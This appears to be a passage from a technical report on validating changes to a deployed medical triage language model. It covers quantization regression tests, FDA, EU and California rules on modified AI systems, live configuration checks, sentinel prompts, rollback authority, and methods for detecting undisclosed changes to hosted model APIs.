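| Right at 16 bits, wrong at 8 | 102 | 13 |
| Wrong at 16 bits, right at 8 | 81 | 3 |
| Churn | 7.0% | 0.8% |
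| Change in accuracy (points) | −0.80 | −0.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.81 to +0.21 | −0.85 to −0.10 |
| Lowest acceptable value | −2 | −1 |

For the main set, the change is (81 − 102)/2,630, or −0.80 points. The standard error is √(0.070/2,630), about 0.51 points, so the interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from about −1.8 to 0.2 points. The copy passes because the lower end is above −2. The 7.0% churn is far above the 1.6% in the null comparison, but that only confirms that rounding changed some answers.

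The copy passes on emergencies too, since −0.85 is above −1. But the whole interval is below zero, so the copy is probably worse at recognizing emergencies, though by an amount the committee had agreed to accept. The best estimate is about 35 more mislabeled emergencies a year.

Two nurses then each read all 199 changed cases and 50 randomly chosen unchanged ones, without knowing which build wrote which suggestion. At two minutes a case, this takes each nurse about eight hours. Like Kaya, the hospital includes unchanged pairs because a review of the changed cases alone would never find scoring that is wrong in the same way for both builds. For open-ended answers with no single correct version, the FDA paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, according to Innolitics.

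The nurses find that nine of the 13 newly missed emergencies came from patients over 70 who described chest discomfort vaguely, as "tightness" or "indigestion that won't settle". The three newly caught emergencies have nothing in common. Errors like these nine would recur, and they affect the patients whom a missed emergency would harm most, so the committee uses its right to block the release and keeps the 16-bit build running on its four GPUs.

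An engineer suggests adding the phrases from those messages to the filter that marks a message as an emergency before the model runs. This may be a good idea, but the hospital can't test it on the same nine messages, because the engineer chose the phrases by reading them. The hospital needs other messages from older patients with chest pain, and it has to test the filter together with the 8-bit copy. It could also try another compression method, but that would produce a new file that needs its own test.

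### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new system processes live traffic without affecting patient care, according to Arnold & Porter's summary of the FDA's description. Both builds would receive each patient's message, but the nurse would see only the old build's suggestion. The hospital would need two more GPUs while it ran both builds, and it would collect about 5,600 pairs of answers in two weeks.

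Shadow testing exposes the new build to conditions that a stored test set lacks, such as the Monday morning rush, an empty cache after a restart, or a patient who pastes in an entire discharge letter. It also shows how often the new build exceeds the ten-second limit. If the system can take actions such as booking appointments, the operator has to connect the shadow copy to a dummy service so that it doesn't book the same appointment as the live system.

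Scoring shadow data against the nurses' decisions will make the old build look more accurate than it is, because the nurses saw its suggestions and sometimes followed them. Shadow running also can't show how nurses would react to the new suggestions, so the next step should be a release to one clinic, with a quick way to roll back to the old build.

### False passes and false alarms

A small test can make a bad update look harmless. Suppose the hospital had tried only 100 messages, and the 8-bit copy had lost 11 correct labels and gained five. McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.21 for a split at least that uneven in either direction, so the difference is "not significant". But the estimated loss is six points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to +2, and reporting this result as proof that the two builds are equivalent would be a serious mistake. Kaya's human labels for Llama-3.2-3B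 had the same problem. The estimated shift was only 0.7 points, but its 90% interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to establish equivalence within five points.

Rare failures are hard to rule out, even when a test finds none. If 1% of all answers were dangerous, 300 independent cases would still contain no dangerous answer about 5% of the time (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n cases without a dangerous answer is 3/n. To show that dangerous answers occur less than once in 10,000 messages, the hospital would need 30,000 such cases, or 75 days of traffic, with somebody checking every answer. A set of difficult cases is more likely to find such a failure, but its failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary messages.

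Running many checks makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital looks for a significant loss in 20 independent subgroups, each at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one check (1 − 0.95^20). Holm's method reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on. The hospital could also repeat any failed check on fresh messages before it rejects the update.

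If an update has to pass 20 independent non-inferiority tests and a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each, it will pass them all only 12% of the time. The hospital should set formal margins only for the few test sets that decide the release and use the rest to choose what the nurses read.

Small losses also add up when each release is compared only with the one before. If five releases each lose 1.5 points, a large test with a two-point margin would usually pass each one, but together they lose 7.5 points. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, because each new drug can be slightly worse than the one it was compared with. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Two policies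 that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most beneficial updates.

The second release in the example would already be three points worse than the last fully validated build and would probably fail. Comparing with the previous release is still useful because it shows which update caused a loss.

To compare every release with the validated build, the hospital has to keep a working copy of that build, including its weights, container image and settings. When the triage protocols change, both builds should search the new ones and the nurses should update the answer key. If the validated build still searched the old protocols, it would lose points for following outdated advice, and a worse release could pass.

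## When a regulator must review the change

The hospital that built its own triage assistant answered to its own committee. Suppose instead that a company sells the same assistant to many hospitals, and that the FDA has cleared it as a medical device. When the company rounds the weights or upgrades the runtime, it still has to choose a tier of testing, and it also has to find out whether the law allows it to release the update without prior outside review.

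### Software changes to a cleared device

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the US reach the market through a *510(k)*, a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under FDA regulations (21 CFR 807.81), the maker must file a new 510(k) before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets either condition. If it decides not to file, it records its reasons in its quality system, where FDA inspectors can examine them later, and releases the update. Devices in the highest risk class go through premarket approval (PMA) instead, and their makers file a supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

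The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, breaks this judgment into a series of questions. A change needs only a written record if its sole purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity and it has no other effect on the device, or if it only returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. Any other change normally requires a new 510(k) if it creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, requires a new or different safeguard against such a harm, or could significantly affect how well the device does the clinical job for which the FDA cleared it.

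The guidance classes a new compiler, driver or library as an infrastructure change, and a move to a new operating system or hardware platform as an architecture change. Neither classification determines whether a company needs to file, so a company that changes its runtime works through the same questions as one that changes its model.

The security exemption applies only if a patch has no other effect on the device. A runtime patch that fixes a vulnerability but also brings a new kernel or a different default temperature does have another effect, so the company has to answer the remaining questions. It may well conclude that a written record is enough, but it needs a regression test to support that conclusion.

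Makers should also revisit the decision if routine testing gives unexpected results. The company might at first decide that 8-bit weights need no 510(k), because the device's purpose and hazards stay the same. If its tests then showed, as the hospital's did, that most of the newly missed emergencies were older patients with chest discomfort, the 8-bit copy would have made a potentially fatal risk worse. The company would have to keep the 16-bit build, find another fix or file a 510(k). The guidance also tells makers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and to compare the device with the last version the FDA cleared, which limits how far a series of small changes can alter it without review.

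A prompt edit is a software change, but the guidance was written before products had system prompts. An engineer can usually trace which functions a line of ordinary code affects, but can't trace the effects of a sentence in a prompt this way. To show that a prompt edit could not significantly affect the device, a company therefore has to test the device with the edited prompt.

### Changes agreed in advance

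A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a change before the maker has made it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final guidance, gives the current recommendations for AI-enabled devices. It applies to 510(k)s, PMAs and De Novo requests. De Novo requests are for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A plan has three parts, which the company might fill in as follows for an 8-bit copy of its assistant.

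| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes the maker plans | Replace the 16-bit weights with 8-bit weights made by one named method |
| Modification Protocol | How the maker will develop, validate and release them | Paired tests on 2,630 random messages and 2,100 emergencies, with margins of two points and one; two nurses read every changed label; first release to one clinic |
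| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the maker will reduce the risks | Fewer GPUs; possible misses of vaguely described emergencies; the nurses can block the release |

Once the FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the company can follow the protocol and, without another submission, release a copy that passes. If a copy fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

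The FDA recommends that the changes in these plans be specific and limited in number, that the maker be able to verify and validate them, and that they stay within the device's intended use. A plan to "adopt better models as they become available" would be too vague. A plan to let patients read the triage labels directly would change the intended use, because a nurse currently decides. Revising an authorized plan generally requires a new marketing submission, so the company can't widen its margin from two points to three after a copy has failed.

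The guidance includes a section on version control for the plan itself, without which the company could lose track of which rules applied to which release. If the FDA authorizes a second plan with a stricter margin for emergencies, an investigator who looks into a missed heart attack needs to know both which build was running and which version of the plan the company used to approve it. The configuration record should therefore give both numbers. Congress also requires a competitor that claims equivalence to the assistant to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one that the company later changed under its plan.

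It is less clear whether a plan can cover a new runtime or prompt. The guidance's previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has six worked examples:

- patient monitoring;
- skin lesions;
- ventilator settings;
- help with acquiring images;
- X-ray checks of feeding tubes;
- an optical imaging system that a company packages with a drug.

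None of these is a chat assistant or involves a system prompt or a document store. The Modification Protocol has four components: data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures. The first two are written for a maker that trains the model, but a company that replaces its runtime does no training. The guidance on hardware mainly covers the equipment that supplies the input, such as another make of scanner, rather than the chip that does the computation.

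Still, the recommendations cover planned "device modifications", and a new runtime modifies the device. The components on performance evaluation and update procedures suit a new runtime or a compressed model as well as a re-trained one. The company would have to argue this without a published example, so it should ask the FDA for feedback before filing. The agency also issued a draft guidance in August 2024 on PCCPs for devices in general, which is less tied to re-training.

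Brad Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein, Becker & Green, said the FDA's draft guidance on AI change control "hugely increases the burden on developers to plan ahead" (McCarty, 2023, *FDA draft guidance for AI change control shifts workload*). McCarty thought makers might gladly accept this burden, because they kept having to return to the FDA for seemingly modest updates. The trade association AdvaMed later called the final version "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for PCCPs (McCarty, 2025, *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*).

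Thompson's point is more serious for products built on another company's model. A maker that trains its own classifier can plan next year's re-training, but the triage company doesn't know what model its developer will release next year, or whether its prompt will still work with it.

### The options in the 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers PCCPs as one route for handling changes. Innolitics reports that Question 22 asks which changes could stay inside the maker's quality system. Under the agency's earlier draft guidance, as Fenwick describes it, a maker would document minor changes within the plan's bounds internally, and would need a "focused review" or a new submission for changes outside them. A focused review would be useful for a change like the 8-bit copy, because the FDA would need to read only one set of paired results instead of reviewing the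 whole device again.

Question 24 concerns updates that a foundation model's developer makes. Every route described so far depends on the device maker deciding on a change, testing it and then releasing it. If the assistant runs on a hosted model and the model's developer updates it overnight, patients get the changed device before the device maker has decided whether to make the change. If the device maker then concludes that the change needed a new 510(k), it has already been selling an uncleared version, and its only quick remedy may be to switch the assistant off.

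According to Covington, the FDA wants to know which contractual arrangements and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate *version pinning*, under which the vendor keeps serving a named version until the maker is ready to switch. The maker can then test the vendor's update before adopting it, like any other change, and could include it in a PCCP if it can describe the new version specifically enough.

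Innolitics had already asked the FDA a version of this question in October 2024, when it sought advice on one of its own products. It proposed repeating a performance test every night and asked whether that would be enough to catch a cloud vendor changing the model unexpectedly. The 2026 paper does not settle the question. The proposed master file would help only if model developers chose to submit one, and the agency acknowledges in Question 25 that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

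Makers will probably have to work with the existing rules for some time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", with a broad document on generative AI and narrower ones on particular topics. Meanwhile, Mondaq notes, in 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to at least two generative tools that draft preliminary findings from chest X-rays. The designation speeds up development and review but is not a clearance.

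### Changes during a clinical trial

In a trial, a change can spoil the data as well as harm a patient. US sponsors that test a device with significant risks need an investigational device exemption (IDE), the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device on patients. Under 21 CFR 812.35, a sponsor normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes the investigational plan. It can make two kinds of change first and notify the agency within five working days:

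- changes to the device that do not significantly alter its design or basic principles of operation, and that respond to information gathered during the investigation;
- changes to the protocol that do not affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the scientific soundness of the plan, or the rights, safety and welfare of the participants.

In both cases the sponsor needs credible evidence that the change qualifies. For the device, that evidence can be test data produced under its design controls, which could include regression test results. The sponsor can report smaller changes, such as those to monitoring procedures, in the annual report.

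Routine maintenance may not meet the condition that a change respond to information gathered during the investigation. If nurses in a trial report that the triage assistant cuts off long explanations, raising the token limit meets this condition. A security patch for the runtime responds to news from the software's developer, so on a strict reading it does not qualify for the five-day route, however small its effect. The sponsor can avoid the problem by describing expected patches, and the test each must pass, in the original plan that the FDA approves.

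The ethics board, called an institutional review board in US regulations, makes a separate decision. Investigators need the board's approval before changing approved research, unless the change is needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change alone, through expedited review, while the full board considers major ones. The regulations do not define "minor", so boards write their own criteria, usually based on whether the change adds risk or affects what participants agreed to.

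A driver update that passes a paired test is a good candidate for expedited review, and the test result is the best evidence the investigators can attach. If the assistant started replying to patients without a nurse, the full board would have to review the change, and participants would probably have to consent again. If the assistant began labeling chest pain "routine", the investigators could switch it off at once and report afterwards. A sponsor that departs from the plan in an emergency to protect a participant must tell the FDA within five working days of learning of the departure.

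Neither approval prevents the change from splitting the data. If the model changes halfway through a trial of 2,000 patients, the trial becomes two trials of about 1,000 each, and only the second tests the version the sponsor intends to sell. It is sometimes better to postpone an optional improvement until the last patient has finished.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding, give a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may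 affect compliance. A new runtime could well be another.

Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The triage assistant's weights are frozen, so this rule does not apply to it. However, the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for every kind of system. A provider that described a move to 8-bit weights in its first assessment, along with the tests and the margin, could therefore rely on that definition. This reading is reasonable, but the Act does not specify how precise the plan has to be. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

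The amount of scrutiny in a new conformity assessment depends on the product. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers do the assessment themselves, so they repeat the paperwork and tests without an outside examiner. Medical devices that already need certification by an independent body go through an outside examination again.

A customer can also trigger the rule, because under Article 25 a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A hospital that compresses a purchased assistant to fit a smaller GPU, against the vendor's instructions, might become the legal provider of a high-risk AI system.

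These duties do not apply yet because the 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An upgrade in 2028 to a recruitment tool released in 2026 could therefore bring the whole system under the Act for the first time, so its maker has a reason to delay improvements.

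### Drug manufacturing

Rules for drug factories start from the opposite presumption. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a new part of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules that covers AI. The draft puts the tested model, the system containing it and the process it supports under change control. The manufacturer must evaluate any change to these and decide whether to re-test the model, and must fully justify any decision not to.

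The draft also covers physical objects that the model uses as input, which device rules rarely do explicitly. For example, if a camera system checks filled vials for cracks and the factory switches to a supplier whose glass is slightly greener, the manufacturer must evaluate the change even though the software is identical.

Annex 22 would not cover the triage assistant or similar systems. The draft applies to static models that give the same output for the same input, and it states that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. Where they use such models for less critical work, qualified staff have to check the output. The draft's requirement to write down the reasons for every decision not to re-test would still suit these systems, because a reviewer can check those reasons years later. Consultation on the draft closed in October 2025.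 A manufacturer should check EudraLex Volume 4, the Commission's collection of GMP rules, for a final text, because revisions could change both the duty to record reasons and the exclusion of language models.

### Frontier models in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

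No official approves the release, and the Act doesn't define "substantially modified." Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could compress their models in the same way and reach different conclusions while both following their own published criteria.

The wording also refers to versions of a *model*, so a developer could argue that a new harness never triggers the duty, even if it reveals a dangerous ability that the published assessment missed. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply with a different harness and no change to its weights. Companies that take the purpose of the law seriously would include harness changes in their criteria.

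### Who decides first

| Rules | What sends a change to outsiders | What the company can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, cleared devices | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change of intended use | Document smaller changes; make the changes in an authorized PCCP |
| FDA, trials (21 CFR 812.35) | Significantly alters the device's design, or affects risk, data or participants' rights | Make a qualifying small change and give notice within five working days |
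| US ethics boards | Any change to the approved research | Remove an immediate hazard |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or changes the purpose; for many uses the provider reassesses itself | Make changes planned at the first assessment |
| Draft Annex 22 | No filing for a change in the AI annex itself; inspectors can examine the reasons | Skip a re-test with full justification |
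| SB 53 | Nothing needs approval; a substantial modification requires a published report | Apply its own criteria for "substantially modified" |

Only the ethics boards review every change. Elsewhere, the company that wants the change decides, at least at first, whether it is large enough to submit for review. An inspector may disagree years later, and a false claim in the file can be costly, but patients will already have used the changed system by then.

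### A pre-agreed plan or a full re-review

The main argument for PCCPs is speed. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If the triage company filed for every monthly update, it would always have about three submissions pending, each for a version its engineers had already replaced. The argument is weaker for security patches, because the 2017 guidance already exempts those that only improve security. It is strongest for patches with side effects, which are common in runtimes, and for repairs to a model that has started to make mistakes.

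As critics of plans point out, the company runs its own tests, but it also does so in an ordinary 510(k), where FDA reviewers mostly read the results. The difference is that in a full re-review the FDA sees how a particular build performed before anyone uses it, while under a plan it sees only the test and the pass mark. An Innolitics consultant described a PCCP to the FDA's advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". That works if the test is good and the company runs it honestly. If not, people outside the company may not find out.

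Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable copy passes by chance. An 8-bit copy whose true loss exactly equals the margin passes a properly designed non-inferiority test about 2.5% of the time. If the engineers try 20 such copies, made with different compression settings and each tested on its own fresh test set, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). With a single shared test set the chance is lower, because the results are correlated, but the engineers then learn which messages they need to get right. A plan should therefore cap the number of attempts, call for new test cases after a few failures and require the company to keep the failed results.

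Benchmarks also go out of date. According to Innolitics, one of the discussion paper's options for monitoring is to re-test a device periodically against its premarket thresholds. If the FDA authorized a plan in 2026 with an answer key based on that year's triage protocols, a build that passes the same test in 2029 may be giving outdated advice. The company could update the key, but it would then be changing the test its own product has to pass, and the FDA may want to approve that.

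A plan keeps each change to the software within the intended use, but the way hospitals use the product can gradually change even when the software doesn't. At first, nurses read each message and use the label as a hint. After two years without an obvious error, a busy clinic may sort the queue by label, and a manager may cut a nursing position. The assistant then works with much less supervision, even though every release has complied with the plan. A new submission would at least require someone to write down how hospitals use the product.

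The FDA is considering a larger version of the same bargain, in which it would accept less premarket evidence in exchange for postmarket monitoring. The monitoring could include drift detection and regular review of real conversations by independent clinicians, and in Question 20 the agency asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of it. Innolitics, which has argued for a 90/10 split of the burden between premarket and postmarket work, says that gathering premarket evidence can bankrupt a company and that monitoring catches failures no one could have predicted. Monitoring does catch such failures, but only after patients have experienced them.

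The sample review may also be slow to find dangerous answers. Suppose clinicians check 50 of the assistant's 2,800 answers a week, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. They would need about 14 weeks to have an even chance of seeing one, and patients would have received about 39 by then. Reviewing only messages about chest pain, breathlessness and similar complaints would find such errors sooner, but somebody has to guess the right complaints in advance.

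It is also unclear whether the industry would accept more monitoring after launch in exchange for lighter review before it. The FDA received more than 100 comments in an earlier consultation on real-world performance. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices reach the market, and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it. Device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules, and lobbying groups opposed universal postmarket requirements. If the FDA relaxed premarket review and then failed to obtain the monitoring, manufacturers would get the lighter review and give nothing in return. Lenz thinks the postmarket ideas may require new legal authority, while the premarket ones appear to fit existing processes, which would make the changes that benefit companies easier to introduce.

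In its comments on the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes using the risk grid to decide the type of submission. It accepts, however, that the severity of an error, users' reliance on the output and human oversight should influence how much evidence a maker provides, including its monitoring after launch. Under this approach, a high-risk assistant would need more testing for a new runtime than a low-risk one, but both would go to the FDA under the same legal test. The 2017 guidance already works roughly this way, since its test is based on significant harm and not on the type of technology.

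Plans suit changes with a stable purpose and a measurable result, such as a new precision, runtime version, driver or chip. For these, the maker can usually say in advance what could go wrong and how many test cases it needs to detect the problem. New users, new permissions and new medical subjects need a full review, just as they need new validation. Replacing the underlying model is more difficult because the purpose stays the same, but the new model can fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the protocol. For a device whose errors can kill, a focused review of the results before release would be a sensible minimum.

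A plan would also be safer if it expired after perhaps two or three years, when the company would have to return with its accumulated results and a current description of how hospitals use the device. The FDA could give the company less control over its own testing. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering whether qualified independent third parties could maintain evaluation datasets and run part of the benchmarking. A third party could refresh the cases each year and keep them hidden from the company's engineers. It would need a steady supply of real patient messages labeled by clinicians, which hospitals would have to agree to provide.

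## Checking that the running system is still the one tested

Approval from a hospital committee or the FDA covers one configuration and protects patients only while the servers run it. A technician may replace a failed GPU with a different type, a restart may load an old settings file, or a vendor may move its hosted model to other chips. Operators that run their own servers can check for such changes directly, but customers of a hosted model have to infer them from its replies and need a contract to cover changes they can't detect that way.

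### Live configuration checks

A *live configuration check* reads the settings in effect on a running server and compares them with the configuration record. For the hospital's triage assistant, a script could run this check after every restart and once a night. It recomputes the hashes of the 30 weights files, which takes a few minutes for 140 GB, and reads the running software's version, start-up options, decoding settings, GPU type and driver. It also compares the full text of a recent request with the approved prompt and template.

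Even if the files match, the model in memory may differ, so the script should also check how much memory the weights occupy, which runtimes commonly log. A figure near 70 GB instead of 140 GB would suggest that the runtime had rounded the weights to 8 bits while loading them.

If a fixed element doesn't match, the script takes the server out of service and the nurses work without suggestions. If the server has switched to the other permitted driver, the script only needs to log the change.

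The script has to run on every server, including the spare. A spare that missed the last two updates does no harm until the main server fails and the spare starts answering every patient. Checking servers one at a time can still miss a routing fault. In the first of Anthropic's three faults of 2025, requests went to servers set up for a different version, and each of those servers may have matched its own specification. To catch this, the hospital can have every server stamp its answers with the version number of the record it was set up from, then count each night the answers that don't carry the expected number.

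### Releasing in stages

A *staged rollout* gives a new build to a few users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. The hospital could start with one clinic, expand to three after a week and to all nine two weeks later. One clinic sends about 310 messages a week. If the new build mislabels one message in 100, about three patients are affected that week, compared with 28 if all nine clinics switched at once.

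A stage this small finds only obvious faults. About 16 of the 310 messages would be emergencies, so a build that missed 10% of emergencies would have a 19% chance of missing none of those 16 (0.9^16). The first clinic can show that labels are missing, that answers take too long or that nurses find the explanations confusing, but it can't replace the paired test.

The hospital should switch each clinic to the new build all at once, so that no nurse sees suggestions from two builds on the same day. It then has to compare each clinic's results with that clinic's earlier results, because clinics differ. The second stage should include the clinic with the oldest patients, since the 8-bit copy failed on their vague descriptions of chest pain.

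### Sentinel prompts

*Sentinel prompts* are fixed inputs with known correct results that software sends through the live system on a schedule. The hospital could write 100 messages from invented patients and send them at intervals throughout each day. These messages have to take the same path as real ones, but the software must remove them before they reach a nurse's queue.

Most of the test messages should be clear cases that the validated build always labels correctly, such as crushing chest pain with sweating. A wrong label on one of these is a reason to call an engineer. A few messages should be borderline between two labels, because a small change in the computation will usually affect those first. Batch size can also change the labels on borderline messages, so for these the hospital should track the share of each label over a day and ignore single answers.

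It also helps to send some messages twice, once with a live search of the triage protocols and once with a fixed set of five passages. If only the answers from the live search change between runs, somebody should look at the documents or the search. If both sets of answers change, the fault is more likely to be in the model, runtime or prompt.

Suppose a router sends 0.8% of requests to a faulty server. If it routes each request independently, the chance that at least one of 100 daily sentinels reaches that server is 55% on the first day and 99.6% within a week. However, Anthropic's router tended to keep a user on the same server, so 100 sentinels from one account might never have reached a faulty one. The hospital should spread its sentinels over many test accounts.

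Sentinels can't measure accuracy, because 100 fixed messages cover so little of what patients write. Engineers also learn the messages and may adjust a prompt until the system passes. Replacing a quarter of the messages every few months, with some overlap, keeps results comparable over time.

### Rollback and authority

Before a release, the hospital should write down what will make it roll the release back. The list might include two wrong labels on clear sentinels, three messages in one day without a valid label, or nurses overruling the assistant twice as often as usual.

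Rolling back means restoring a whole version of the configuration record. An engineer who restores the old container but keeps the new system prompt creates a combination that nobody has tested. The triage protocols are an exception and should not be rolled back, because the old ones may contain dangerous advice. The engineer should run the configuration check and the sentinels before the restored build receives patients' messages again. The engineer should also practise the procedure occasionally, since a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

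| Action | Who may authorize it |
|---|---|
| Take a server out of service after a failed check | The monitoring software, automatically |
| Switch off suggestions at one clinic or all nine | Any nurse or on-call engineer |
| Return to the previous release | The on-call engineer; also the security officer if an old flaw would return |
| Extend a release to more clinics | A committee member who isn't responsible for the release date |
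| Resume a release after a rollback, or change the sentinels or alert limits | The triage committee |

Stopping the assistant needs less authority than starting it because the nurses can work without it. If an operator's staff can't work without their AI system, perhaps because the operator has cut jobs, switching it off will be much harder to authorize.

### What the customer of a hosted model can't see

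A company that uses a model through a vendor's API sees the model's name, the reply and a token count. It normally can't see the numerical precision, the chips, the batch size or which server answered. Some companies resell many hosts' models through one API, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that these resellers acknowledge that their suppliers quantize models to different levels.

Vendors may also change decoding without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, cites the company's earlier finding that a model developer's own service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. A presence penalty lowers the score of every token already in the reply. A customer who tested the downloaded weights without the penalty would not have tested the configuration the developer sells.

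### The two-sample test of 2024

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how a customer can detect such differences from text alone with a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the vendor and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each prompt from both, and compares the two sets of replies.

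The test measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the vendor returns only text. Let A be the average count for two replies from the trusted copy, B the average for two from the vendor, and C the average for one from each. The maximum mean discrepancy is A + B − 2C, apart from a scaling factor. If the sources are identical, the three averages are about equal, so the result is near zero. If A is 20, B is 24 and C is 19, the result is 6, so two replies from the same source are, on average, more alike than two from different sources.

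To decide whether a value of 6 is large, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the value, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts with ten replies to each and at most 50 tokens per reply. The alterations were rounding to lower precision and *watermarking*, which adjusts word choice so that software can later recognize the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

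In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services (35%) differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's services failed every test, and some services were further from the original than a different company's model would have been. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that nobody shared the results with any provider before publication.

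The hosts have since changed their models and software, so these results are out of date. They show that undisclosed differences were common, but a customer can't use them to choose a host now. A difference also doesn't necessarily make a host's output worse. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

### Cheaper monitoring since 2025

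A test that needs hundreds of replies becomes expensive when a customer runs it every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter, "x", and asked for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Those values vary slightly between requests, so they averaged them over many requests and compared the averages from different periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for the 2024 test.

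The team watched 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these changes were real. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

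*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the text of replies, because only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large reseller, returned token probabilities. The method uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two candidates for the reply's first token are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and a prompt that used to produce either token starts to produce only one. To find border inputs, the team sent short random prompts three times each and kept those whose replies differed.

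With five such prompts and three replies to each, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year per service. The team checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In a later survey of 131 services, the method found border inputs on 78%. It failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows whether answers got worse. The company that sells the triage assistant could run one of them every hour and follow any alarm with its paired behavioural test, which costs far more.

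Substitution is harder to detect when a vendor answers only some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* uses the fact that legitimate changes, such as a different temperature or penalty, make all the replies slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stay unlikely. The method finds the temperature at which the replies look most typical overall, then counts those still more than three standard deviations from what the claimed model would be expected to write. It flags the service if the count exceeds what the real model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate setups.

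When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 services that ran the model they claimed to at most 6.9% of the time. TokenRhythm's adapted version of the 2024 test detected nothing at the same rate of substitution, although a company testing its own method against rivals has an interest in the result. The method almost never detected one copy of the previous Qwen release, even when that copy answered a quarter of the requests under ordinary user settings.

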